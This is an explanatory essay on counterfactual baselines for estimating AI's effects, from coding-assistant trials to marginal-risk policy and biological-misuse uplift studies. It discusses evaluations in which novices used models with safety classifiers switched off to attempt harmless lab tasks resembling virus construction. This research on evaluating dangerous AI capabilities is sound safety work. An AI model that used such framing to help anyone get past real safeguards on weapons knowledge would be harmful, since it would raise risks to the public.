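# Counterfactual baselines: estimating what would have happened without AI

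## What does it mean to say that AI caused an outcome?

A counterfactual is what would have happened to the same people, firm or economy if some cause had been absent. Every claim that AI raised output, helped an attacker or earned a profit compares what happened with a counterfactual in which that AI was absent. Researchers can measure what happened, but they have to estimate the counterfactual. They state the effect relative to a reference point called the baseline, such as "internet access only" or "the software tools of 2021".

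When a programmer fixes a bug in two hours with an AI coding assistant, the assistant's effect depends on how long the fix would have taken by hand. If it would have taken three hours, the assistant saved her an hour, but if it would have taken ninety minutes, the assistant slowed her down by thirty. Nobody knows how long it would have taken, because she fixed the bug only once. Asking her to repeat the job without AI won't tell us, since she now knows where the bug is.

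Statisticians write Y(1) for the outcome with the treatment, here the AI, and Y(0) for the outcome without it. These are called potential outcomes. Jerzy Neyman used the idea for experiments in 1923, and Donald Rubin later extended it to causal questions in general. The individual effect is the difference, Y(1) − Y(0), which is 2 − 3 = −1 hour in the first version of the story. For any one person at any one time, we can observe Y(1) or Y(0), but never both. *Statistics and Causal Inference* (Holland, 1986) named this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Holland also insisted that an effect is always relative to another cause, so "the effect of AI" has no definite meaning until someone specifies the alternative, and the answer depends on which alternative they choose.

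Holland saw two ways around the problem. The first is to assume that the subject responds the same way each time and isn't changed by earlier trials. We make this assumption when we flick a light switch off and on and conclude that it controls the lamp. The assumption is harder to defend for programmers, because they learn. The second is to estimate the average effect over a group instead of the effect on each individual. The average effect equals the average of Y(1) minus the average of Y(0). This helps because the two averages can come from different people.

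### Four programmers

The figures below are invented, and show what no real study can show, namely both outcomes for everybody.

| Programmer | Y(0): hours without AI | Y(1): hours with AI | Effect | Chooses to use AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 3 | +1 | No |
| Ben | 3 | 3 | 0 | No |
| Chloe | 6 | 4 | −2 | Yes |
| Dev | 9 | 6 | −3 | Yes |
| Average | 5 | 4 | −1 | |

AI saves this group an hour per task on average. In practice, at least half of such a table is blank. *Problem of causal inference* illustrates this with a patient who can have the standard treatment or the new surgery, but not both. An analyst looking back sees only Chloe and Dev's average of 5 hours with AI and Ana and Ben's average of 2.5 hours without it, so AI appears to double the time a task takes.

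The sign is wrong because Chloe and Dev were slower to begin with. Without AI, they would have averaged 7.5 hours, 5 more than Ana and Ben. AI saved them 2.5 hours, which left the misleading gap of 5 − 2.5 = 2.5 hours. This is a selection effect, a distortion caused by differences between the people in the two groups.

Real workplaces show the same pattern. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba. In early 2024, the company gave 2,895 of 5,940 new customer-service agents an assistant that drafts a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a proposed solution. Agents could send, edit or ignore the drafts. Those with the lowest past ratings used the drafts at a rate of 39.3%, compared with 18.3% for the top fifth. Anyone who compared heavy users with light ones would have blamed the assistant for weaknesses the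 agents already had.

Selection can also make the tool look more effective than it is, if early adopters are the keenest and most skilled people in the office. The problem can remain even when the analyst compares people with themselves. Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill (2026), in *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity*, followed 16,223 Microsoft engineers for 43 weeks and asked whether weeks of heavy use of the coding assistant Copilot were just busy weeks, in which more of everything gets done. They compared weeks with equal coding time and ran seven further checks, but they state that their result still depends on the assumption that the weeks do not differ in any other relevant way.

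Random assignment removes the need for that assumption. Suppose a lottery picks two of the four programmers to use AI, and the other two work without it as a control group, standing in for the counterfactual. There are six possible pairs the lottery could pick, and the AI pair's average minus the control pair's average would be −4.5, −2.5, −2, 0, +0.5 or +2.5 hours, depending on the pair. The mean of those six differences is −1, the true average effect, because slow and fast programmers are equally likely to be assigned AI.

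### Luck, averages and single cases

A single lottery can still give a misleading estimate by chance. The +2.5 above comes from the draw that picks Chloe and Dev, which is the same comparison that misled the analyst. A confidence interval indicates how large this kind of chance error might be. A 95% interval comes from a procedure that, over many repetitions of the trial, would catch the true value about 95 times in 100. If a trial estimates a 10% saving with an interval running from a 5% loss to a 25% saving, the data are consistent with both a slight harm and a large benefit, so it would be a mistake to report that AI "had no effect". Intervals narrow slowly as trials grow, and halving the width takes roughly four times as many people. They also account only for chance, so a comparison of self-selected users with non-users, run on ten million people, would give a very narrow interval around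 the wrong number.

Even a precisely estimated average effect may be far from the effect on most individuals. At Alibaba, access to the assistant raised customer ratings by an average of 0.042 points on a five-point scale. Ratings rose by 0.812 points for the lowest-rated fifth of agents and fell by 0.283 points for the top fifth. Ni and colleagues suspect that the tool disrupted the best agents' routines, citing what they call suggestive evidence that these agents took longer to return to a customer after switching to another chat.

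The gap between group and individual matters most when somebody asks about one event, such as whether a novice who completed a dangerous laboratory procedure with a chatbot would have failed without it. *Bounding Causes of Effects with Mediators* (2019) distinguishes the "effects of causes", which trials estimate, from the "causes of effects", which this question is about. Knowing the first does not settle the second. Suppose 20 of 100 novices succeed without AI and 30 of 100 succeed with it. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) gives a bound by which the probability that AI made the difference for one particular success is at least 1 − 1/(30/20), or one third. The probability is exactly one third if AI caused nobody to fail, because 20 of the 30 would then have succeeded anyway. But the totals would be the same if AI had caused all 20 novices who could succeed alone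 to fail and enabled 30 others to succeed, in which case all 30 successes would be due to AI. Because the trial results fit both possibilities, a success rate that less than doubles does not show that AI probably made no difference to a particular success.

### Where AI strains the method

Calculating an effect from the lottery assumes that the treatment is one well-defined thing, that treating one person does not affect another, and that the control group does not get the treatment. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who had run or were running such trials, and found that all three assumptions were hard to meet.

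The pill in a drug trial stays the same throughout, but when the treatment is a language model, a company can update it halfway through the study without telling anyone. One interviewee working on a cybersecurity study noticed that a model had started refusing more requests, although its name hadn't changed. If the update reaches every participant at the same time, the comparison can still be valid, but it measures the effect of a system that changed during the study rather than the effect of a fixed model.

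A treatment may also combine AI with other components. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) randomised grades within 18 Tennessee middle schools to practise mathematics on the Khan Academy website with its AI tutor, Khanmigo. Scores rose, but the median student sent the tutor no message on two thirds of practice days, and the gains resembled those that other research attributes to Khan Academy practice without AI. The trial therefore gives good evidence about the effect of the whole package, but little evidence about how much the tutor contributed.

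Spillover is an effect of AI on people who do not use it themselves. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, a 2026 framework, gives the example of an employee who passes AI-written templates to colleagues in the control group. The colleagues improve, the gap between the groups narrows, and the trial understates the tool's effect. Spillover was less likely at Alibaba than in most settings, since 84% of its official agents worked entirely from home and each handled customers alone.

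Contamination means that people who are supposed to go without AI use it anyway. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues observed that control participants with an internet connection can easily find a chatbot, whereas control patients in a drug trial usually cannot get the drug. Sometimes the control group is not even told to avoid AI. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025) describes a large experiment in which Microsoft and firms in several industries gave some workers an assistant built into Word, Outlook and Teams. Most workers could also use ChatGPT or something like it. The experiment therefore measures what Copilot adds for people who already have access to other AI, and a small effect would not imply that AI as a whole has a small effect.

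Most of these leaks bias the estimate towards zero, but a reader cannot assume that the true effect is larger than the reported one. Control participants who know they are missing out may become discouraged and work less, which inflates the apparent benefit. Others may work harder to prove that they can do without AI, which reduces it.

### Being offered AI and using it

At Alibaba, the lottery determined which agents had access to the assistant but not which of them used it, and 17.9% of those with access never did. The effect of having access is therefore a separate question from the effect of using the assistant.

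The effect of offering the tool, which statisticians call the intention-to-treat effect, compares everyone who had access with everyone who did not, regardless of who used it. Access cut the time agents needed to identify a customer's issue by 8.2%, or 3.2 seconds. This estimate is useful to a manager deciding whether to buy the assistant, because some of her staff will not use it either.

The effect of use applies to people who use the tool because they were offered it. Comparing users with non-users would reintroduce the selection problem, so Ni and colleagues divide the effect of the offer by the amount of use it produced. Agents used the drafts in roughly a quarter of their chats, so the effect of use is about four times as large, a 32.3% cut in identification time for an agent who goes from never using the drafts to always using them. This calculation is valid only if access changes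 nothing for agents who ignore the tool, and the researchers found no significant change among agents who never used it. The estimate for full use is less secure because only 6.2% of the agents with access used the drafts in every chat, so it extrapolates well beyond most of the data. Agents presumably used the drafts where they expected them to help, and the remaining chats might gain less.

The Microsoft experiment estimates the effect of use by comparing regular Copilot users with similar-looking workers who had no access, so it relies partly on the two groups being alike. In Tennessee, assignment to the programme raised scores by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, and the implied effect of a full year of active participation was 0.14. A claim that AI improved an outcome by a given amount can refer to the effect of assignment or the effect of use, and the larger figure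 tends to be repeated more widely.

### Saying exactly what the number is

An estimand is the exact quantity a study aims to estimate. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) offers a template for stating it: "the effect of *AI system* on *human outcome* for *population* compared with *counterfactual*". People in AI policy commonly use "uplift" to mean the change in human performance that access to AI causes. The paper recommends the template's wording instead because "uplift" suggests an improvement, though the change can be zero or negative.

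It was negative in a well-known trial of AI coding tools by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) asked developers to list real tasks in their own projects, then used a simulated coin flip to allow or forbid AI for each task. The lottery assigned tasks rather than people, so each developer worked under both conditions. The template fills in as follows.

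| Part of the estimand | METR's trial |
|---|---|
| AI system | Permission to use any AI tools available in February–June 2025, mostly the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet |
| Human outcome | Hours to complete a task, as the developer reported them, including changes after review |
| Population | 16 experienced developers and 246 tasks, averaging 2.0 hours, in projects they had worked on for five years on average |
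| Counterfactual | The same tasks with generative AI forbidden and search engines allowed |

The effect is the average time with AI allowed divided by the average time with AI forbidden, minus 1. It was 0.19, so a task that would take two hours without AI took about two hours and 23 minutes with AI allowed. Developers who had permission could still choose not to use AI, so this is the effect of being allowed to use it. The phrase "AI slows programmers down" leaves out every row of the table, and Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to later models or other kinds of work.

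Three standard tests apply to any estimate of AI's effect. Construct validity is how well a study's treatment, comparison and measurements match what it claims to study. Internal validity is how much of the difference between the groups is explained by the AI and nothing else. External validity is how well the result holds for other people, tasks, settings and AI systems.

A study can use a sound comparison but a poor measure of the outcome. Lines of code are a poor measure of productivity because AI can write longer code that does no more, and random assignment doesn't fix that. For this reason, METR defined its tasks before randomizing them. At Alibaba, customers gave higher ratings but came back with the same problem within three days as often as before, so whether service improved depends on which measure the reader has in mind.

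Researchers can estimate what would have happened without AI in four ways. They can use a control group of similar people who were randomly assigned to go without AI. If there was no random assignment, they can use firms or regions that AI has not yet reached, sometimes combined into a weighted blend known as a synthetic control. They can also extend the trend from before AI arrived and count any departure from it as the effect. Finally, they can ask workers or experts what they think would have happened, which is often the only option.

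## Which world without AI should be the comparison?

"Without AI" can mean at least four things: without one particular model, without any of one company's models, without any generative AI (systems that produce text, code or images on request), or with only the technology of a fixed year, such as 2021. The same facts can give an effect of zero under one of these baselines and a large effect under another.

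Suppose one company makes models A and B, and a rival makes model C. Novices attempting a difficult laboratory procedure succeed 10% of the time without generative AI and 30% of the time with any one of the three models. Having more than one model doesn't improve their chances. Suppose also that search engines and instructional videos have improved since 2021 for reasons unrelated to generative AI, and that novices with the tools of 2021 succeeded 6% of the time.

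| World used for comparison | Success rate there | Effect, in percentage points | Decision it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today, without model A | 30% | 0 | Whether to release A |
| Today, without A and B | 30% | 0 | What their maker should answer for |
| Today, without any generative AI | 10% | 20 | What to do about AI's effect on society |
| The technology of 2021 | 6% | 24 | Whether the danger is growing over the long run |

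Someone deciding whether to release A controls only A. If B and C will stay available, blocking A protects nobody and deprives its honest users of a useful tool. But the decision concerns the future, so this baseline needs a forecast of what rivals will do. If B and C were due six months after A, releasing A would add 20 points for six months and nothing after that. Users also improve with practice. One practitioner whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed complained that studies confuse how well people use an AI system now with how well they would use it a few years after launch. Safety decisions often depend on that later level of skill.

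The company-wide baseline matters for liability because, if courts looked at one model at a time, a company could make each of its models look harmless by selling two. Suppose the rival had no model. Removing A alone would still change nothing, since novices would switch to B, but removing both would cause a 20-point drop.

A government planning for AI's effects on crime or employment has little use for the first two rows, because it needs to know the effect of generative AI as a whole. To track a danger over decades, it also needs a fixed reference point.

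Studies use different baselines. Microsoft's Copilot experiment measured what one product added for workers who mostly had other AI already, which is close to the first row. The baseline in METR's trial with programmers excluded all generative AI but allowed search engines, as in the third row. Because the baselines differ, the two results can't be used to rank the tools. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees noted that even the programmers who went without Copilot in earlier studies had some technology to help them, such as editors that complete a half-typed line of code.

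### When removing one model changes nothing

Removing any one of the three models has no effect, because novices still have the other two. The three separate effects add up to zero, but removing all three models lowers the success rate by 20 points. Lawyers and philosophers call this overdetermination, which means that an outcome has more than one cause that would have been enough to produce it. We know the success rate in every possible world here and still can't say how much A contributed, which is a different problem from not knowing whether a particular novice would have succeeded alone.

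Courts normally ask whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's act. The standard counterexample is two fires that merge and burn down a house, when either would have burned it down alone. Under the but-for test, neither fire caused the damage, so the people who started them could both escape liability. In *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway* (1920), the Minnesota Supreme Court rejected this result and held that a railway could be liable if its fire was a substantial element in the damage, even if another fire would have done the same.

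Misuse of AI will often differ slightly from the two fires, because the novice probably used one model and had the others only as backups. Philosophers call this preemption. It troubled David Lewis, whose 1973 theory explained causation in terms of counterfactuals, because a simple comparison implies that the model the novice used caused nothing. In 1985 the legal scholar Richard Wright offered a test that handles both kinds of case. Under this test, something is a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. The novice, the equipment and model A's instructions form such a set, which would not be sufficient without A's instructions. Model B's instructions don't belong to any such set, because the novice never asked for them.

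Therefore, A can help to cause a particular disaster even if releasing it does not make any disaster more likely. A court would care whether A helped to cause the disaster, while whoever decides on the release would care whether it makes one more likely. How far courts will apply this reasoning to AI developers is largely unsettled.

Wright's test identifies the contributors but doesn't measure how much each one contributed. In 1953, the economist Lloyd Shapley proposed crediting each contributor with the average change it makes when contributors arrive one at a time, across all possible orders. In this case, the first model to arrive adds 20 points and the others add nothing. Three models can arrive in six orders, and each comes first in two of them, so each gets (2 × 20) ÷ 6, or about 6.7 points. The shares add up to the full 20. Interchangeable contributors always get equal shares, and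 a contributor that never changes anything gets none.

This is a fair way to split a bill, for example if three developers had to pay into a compensation fund. But it is a poor guide to decisions, because withdrawing A would not lower the success rate at all, even though A's share is 6.7 points. The shares also depend on who counts as a contributor, which no experiment could settle. If we count companies instead of models, each company gets 10 points, although the maker of A and B had 13.3 when we counted models. If we instead add the novice to the three models, because no model achieves anything without the novice, the novice gets 15 points and each model gets only 1.7.

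### The case for marginal risk

"Marginal risk" is the usual name in AI safety policy for the risk that a model adds to what existing technology already makes possible. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) brought the idea into the debate. A foundation model is a general-purpose model trained on broad data. It is open if anyone can download its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The paper defines the marginal risk of open models as the extent to which they increase the risk of deliberate misuse "beyond closed foundation models or pre-existing technologies", such as web search.

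They objected that demonstrations of dangerous output prove little by themselves. A model that explains how to write a fraudulent email adds little to the danger if fraudsters can already find good templates and email filters catch the results. They examined research on seven kinds of misuse, including disinformation, biological weapons and scams, and concluded that most of it did not clearly assess how much danger open models added.

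Kapoor and colleagues proposed a six-step analysis, which *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access* (2024) lists. The analyst identifies the threat, then assesses the risk and the defences that exist without open models. The analyst then gives evidence of the added risk, assesses how easily society could defend against it, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues thought researchers had been talking past each other partly because their studies covered different subsets of these steps.

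The argument for judging a model by its marginal risk is strongest when restricting the model would mean losing benefits. Open models let outside researchers inspect a system and let smaller firms compete. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, add that users can run them where sensitive data must stay on the premises, and can adapt them to languages that large companies neglect. A regulator who blocks a model because of all the harm it could help people do, including harm they could do without it, gives up these benefits and may prevent no harm.

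However, the "or" in Kapoor and colleagues' definition allows two different baselines. Suppose that A is open and that B and C are closed, so that people can use them only through their makers' services. A then adds 20 points compared with web search but nothing compared with the closed models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends that policymakers focus on marginal risk, but it describes the baseline as the risk society is used to from earlier technologies such as search engines. Two officials who both promise to follow marginal risk could reach opposite decisions about the same model because they chose different baselines.

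The comparison with closed models also leaves out what their makers can do later. A company can monitor a closed model, ban a user or withdraw the model, while copies of an open model stay on people's computers. If the makers of B and C started blocking questions about the procedure, novices would keep their 30% success rate by using A. A's marginal effect would then rise from zero to 20 points without any change to A. Tse and colleagues call open release "one-directional" for this reason, and want capability tests before an open release to trigger precautions earlier than they would for a closed model.

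Estimates of marginal risk can also go out of date quickly. In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk to be low for automated detection of software vulnerabilities. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might meet the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. A model can reach that threshold by, for example, finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Astra is not an open model, so this doesn't refute the earlier judgement, which concerned open models. Kapoor and colleagues had also written that the risk would change as models and defences developed. But a policy that relied on their 2024 finding would need an updated estimate by now.

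### How a moving baseline hides change

If the baseline includes existing models, it moves with every release. A regulator might allow any model that raises the novices' success rate by less than 3 percentage points above what is already possible. If ten models come out one after another and each adds 2 points, all ten pass, and the success rate climbs from 10% to 30%. One practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues called this a "boiling frog" problem. Each change is so small that nobody notices the total increase in capability.

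Interchangeable models pose a different problem. The first one adds 20 points and fails the regulator's test. Once someone releases it anyway, perhaps in a country without such a test, each later model adds nothing and passes. The rule therefore rewards companies for waiting until a less careful rival releases one first.

This may happen even without a careless rival. If the makers of A, B and C apply on the same day, each can argue that its own model will make no difference because the others are about to release theirs. If the regulator accepts all three arguments, all three models are released, as the makers forecast. Novices then become three times as likely to succeed, though no single approval is to blame for the increase.

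A defender of marginal risk can fairly reply that it was never meant to judge a whole series of releases. Refusing the tenth model in the first story would save 2 points, not 20, so a regulator who counts all 20 will overestimate what the refusal can achieve. The arithmetic seems right to me, but it leaves no one responsible for the total. A regulator who cares about the total has to measure it separately and set a limit on it.

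### Fixing the year

One way to measure the total is to choose a year and compare every later model with that year's technology. In the ten-model example, the second model would then show an effect of 4 points and fail the 3-point test. The regulator would see the problem after two releases instead of ten.

A study run today cannot recreate the conditions of 2021, because websites have changed, search engines now show AI-written answers, and most volunteers have used chatbots. The practitioner who described the "boiling frog" problem doubted that even a study repeated after six months would be comparable, since people would have become more familiar with language models. Trials of biological misuse commonly give the control group internet access only, but today's internet at best approximates the older one. Old models are easier to preserve than old websites. A researcher could give a control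 group the same open model in 2026 and in 2030, but could not recruit the same people with the same habits.

A comparison with a fixed year also includes the effects of changes that have nothing to do with AI. In the laboratory example, 4 of the 24 points came from better search engines and videos, and that part will tend to grow the further back the chosen year is. Laboratories and suppliers may also have become better at spotting suspicious behaviour since 2021, and if so, the rise in the novices' success rate overstates the rise in danger.

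Choosing an early baseline year does not guarantee a world without generative AI. OpenAI began offering access to its language model GPT-3 in 2020, and GitHub released a preview of Copilot in 2021. Researchers who define the baseline as "the tools of 2021" need to specify whether it includes these two.

Finally, a fixed baseline becomes less useful for individual decisions as technology advances. Once every new model easily beats the tools of 2021, the test gives the same result for all of them, and a company can't learn from it whether its next release will make matters worse. A trial could avoid choosing one baseline by assigning three groups to older tools, existing models and the new model. This would estimate both the total change and the change the new model adds, but it would need more participants. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees made a less demanding suggestion: researchers should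 state which technology the AI replaces, agree on standard sets of tools for common settings, and choose the baseline to fit the decision the study will inform.

### Baselines in company rules and law

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company handles models that could cause severe harm. For biological and chemical weapons, it uses a fixed year as the baseline. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance (relative to unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021)" in creating known threats. The framework also requires that any danger it tracks be "net new", meaning that people could not cause the same harm with existing tools (for example, those of 2021) and without frontier AI. Excluding frontier AI partly addresses the GPT-3 problem, but the wording of the High threshold does not repeat that exclusion.

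For AI that speeds up AI research, the baseline year is 2024 instead. A model reaches the High threshold if its effect is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, relative to the researchers' "2024 baseline". The Critical threshold includes achieving a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeping up that pace for several months. The framework names no year for cybersecurity. A model reaches High there if it removes "existing bottlenecks" to large-scale attacks, and what counts as existing will presumably change.

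OpenAI uses fixed baselines to decide whether a model is dangerous enough to need special safeguards, but the strength of those safeguards can depend on a moving baseline. If another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm the facts, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, and announce it publicly. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the other developer's. The clause covers Critical systems, but it permits OpenAI only to weaken its safeguards, and only under these conditions. Fortune (2025) went further, reporting that the company would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one.

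I find the condition about overall risk less reassuring than it sounds. If the rival releases C with no safeguards, novices can reach a 30% success rate whatever OpenAI does. Weakening the safeguards on an interchangeable model then adds no risk, so the condition is met. OpenAI must still stay more protective than the rival, but the weaker the rival's safeguards are, the less this requires.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal obligations in California and the European Union, keeps the 2021 baseline for the second of three risk tiers for biological and chemical weapons. The first tier covers models that offer minimal advantage over "publicly available information or search engines" and doesn't specify a year. As search engines improve, a model could fit both tiers if it offers little beyond today's internet but a great deal beyond the tools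 of 2021. All this wording may change soon, since OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would develop the Preparedness Framework further, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite was under way.

California chose a baseline that ignores rival models. Its law SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, defined as foreseeable risks that a model will "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over a billion dollars in damage, in a single incident. The definition leaves out risks from information that the public can already get in much the same form "from a source other than a foundation model". A developer can therefore point to a textbook or an ordinary website that gives the same information, but developers of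 interchangeable models can't excuse their own models by pointing to each other's.

If somebody publishes a model's answer on a website, the information is then available from a source that is not a foundation model, and it is unclear from the definition whether its origin matters. The exclusion also applies only to information. A model that diagnoses a novice's failed experiment may be giving help that no website offers, even if every fact it uses is public.

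A model can "materially contribute" to a harm that would have happened anyway, so the phrase is closer to the court's reasoning about the merged fires than to a but-for test. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* contrasts the phrase with the narrower standard in New York's RAISE Act, then still a bill, which required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities.

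The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) compares one AI model with another. Its safety chapter concerns the few companies with the most advanced models. A company that has signed the code must normally have independent evaluators test its model, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. One way to qualify for an exemption is to show that the model is "similarly safe" to a reference model already shown to comply. The company compares benchmark results and characteristics such as architecture. It usually has this information only for its own models, so most comparisons will be with its own earlier models. Companies can also be exempt from publishing summaries for models that are "similarly safe or safer", according to the *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

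This comparison estimates whether a new model is more dangerous than one that regulators already accept, not what would happen without AI. A model could therefore pass while adding a great deal to what people can do with search engines alone. A careless rival can't lower the standard, because its model would have to comply with the code before it could serve as the reference. The standard could still drift gradually if a model that qualified by comparison can serve as the reference for the next one. Requiring a full assessment of every reference model would prevent most of this drift.

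## What do trials of biological misuse compare AI users with?

Most trials of biological misuse give one group AI and the internet, and give the control group the internet alone. The baseline is therefore today's world without generative AI. Researchers have to remove AI from the control group's internet access and keep the group from using it throughout the trial. They also need a task that is similar enough to making a weapon to be informative, but that doesn't teach anyone how to make one.

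### Attacks planned on paper

The earliest trials kept the task safe by asking people only to write plans. In January 2024, the research organisation RAND reported on a trial in which 12 teams of three planned a biological attack. Some teams had only the internet, and others had the internet and one of two language models. Experts scored the plans and found no statistically significant difference. Teams with one model scored slightly lower than the internet-only teams and teams with the other scored slightly higher, but with so few teams, a single unusually good one could have produced either gap. Participants complained that the models refused their requests, so the study measured how much the models helped with their safeguards on.

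In the same month, OpenAI published a study of 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. The biologists given GPT-4 used a research version that did not refuse requests. On a ten-point scale, access to GPT-4 raised the accuracy of the biologists' answers by an average of 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. Both studies took place before Google started putting AI-written answers at the top of ordinary search results in May 2024, so it was easier than it is now to arrange a control group that used the internet without AI.

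In 2025, Anthropic reported a larger effect in a trial of its model Claude Opus 4. People planning how to acquire a biological weapon scored about 2.5 times as high with the model as people who had only the internet. The result contributed to the company's decision to release Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. Outsiders can't easily judge the comparison, because Anthropic withheld many details of the method for safety reasons. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting such tests, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) note that Anthropic described an internet-only condition as "2023 level online resources", and that parts of the internet had already changed a good deal since 2023.

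A high-scoring plan may also be useless. In an earlier Anthropic trial, even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made the attack fail.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week trial of whether AI helps people do laboratory work, not just describe it. The nonprofit Active Site ran the trial in a laboratory from June to August 2025 with 153 novices. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques, and 81% were undergraduates. Participants were randomly assigned, 77 to use AI and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone.

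The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the safety classifiers (filters that detect and block dangerous requests) switched off. The control group could use search engines, scientific databases, textbooks and YouTube, and could read online forums. The researchers barred both groups from posting on forums and blocked email and messaging, so that nobody could ask an expert for help. A real novice could write to a professor with a cover story, or pay someone for help. If AI partly replaces that kind of help, a trial that rules it out will overstate how much AI adds.

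Participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. Staff told them what to achieve but not how, and trained them only in safety. The five tasks together resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence, but the materials were harmless and the tasks were not linked into a single project. The main outcome was the share of participants who completed all three tasks in the core workflow. The scientists who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

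Five people in the control group completed the workflow, compared with four in the AI group.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |
| Core: growing cells | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Core: assembling DNA | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Core: producing a harmless virus | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
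| Warm-up: measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Extension: measuring genetic material | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |

All six intervals include 1, the value for no effect. The AI group came closest to a clear advantage in growing cells, where they also succeeded about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who met the attendance requirement, 80% of AI users succeeded at this task, compared with 63% of the control group, a statistically significant difference. However, people decided whether to keep attending after they were randomly assigned to a group, so excluding the absentees could bring back the selection problem that random assignment was meant to solve. Hong and colleagues also tested several tasks without adjusting for the number of tests, which makes it more likely that one result would be significant by chance.

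The AI group looks better when the tasks are split into smaller steps. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group than of the comparison group reached the step. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because someone who never starts a task also misses every later step in it. Hong and colleagues allowed for this by modelling how far each person got, and estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further.

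### What the null result can exclude

Statistical power is the probability that a trial will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Hong and colleagues planned for 90% power, assuming that 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the workflow. So few people finished in either group that the trial had much less power than planned. With about 76 people in each group and a 6.6% completion rate in the control group, the trial would have had 80% power only if AI had raised the rate to roughly 20 to 22%, depending on the test used, or about 16 people. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, raising the rate to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

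Power describes what a trial was likely to detect, but the confidence interval is a better guide to what the data rule out. The completion rate was 1.4 percentage points lower with AI, with an interval from 9.9 points lower to 6.9 points higher. The trial is strong evidence against the 21.6-point rise that its designers planned for, and against the increase that many experts expected. It doesn't rule out a rise from 6.6% to 13%, which would about double the number of novices who succeed. It also doesn't show that AI hinders novices, even though fewer AI users finished.

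The main result also depends on a few people. In the control group, 14 people assembled the DNA and 9 produced the virus. If success at the two tasks were unrelated, we would expect fewer than two people to do both, but at least five did. A few participants were probably much more capable than the rest, and random assignment could easily have put one or two more of them in either group.

Because so few participants finished, Hong and colleagues later combined all five tasks in a Bayesian model, which gives a probability for each possible size of the effect. They estimate that AI multiplies the success rate on a single hypothetical "typical" task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% chance that the true figure is between 0.74 and 2.62. For the core workflow, the estimate is 1.32, with a range from 0.69 to 2.35.

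The workflow estimate is above 1, although fewer AI users completed the workflow, because the model also uses results from tasks on which the AI group did better. That is reasonable if AI helps about equally with each task, but more doubtful if, as the chat transcripts suggest, AI is good at explaining how to look after cells and bad at choosing pieces of DNA. The researchers also chose this analysis after seeing the results. A modest benefit is the most likely reading, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence against a very large one.

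### Similar models, but on a computer

Computer-based work produced very different results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), mainly from the AI data company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, gave 57 novices biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. The participants used many of the same models as those in the laboratory trial, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so better models cannot explain the difference.

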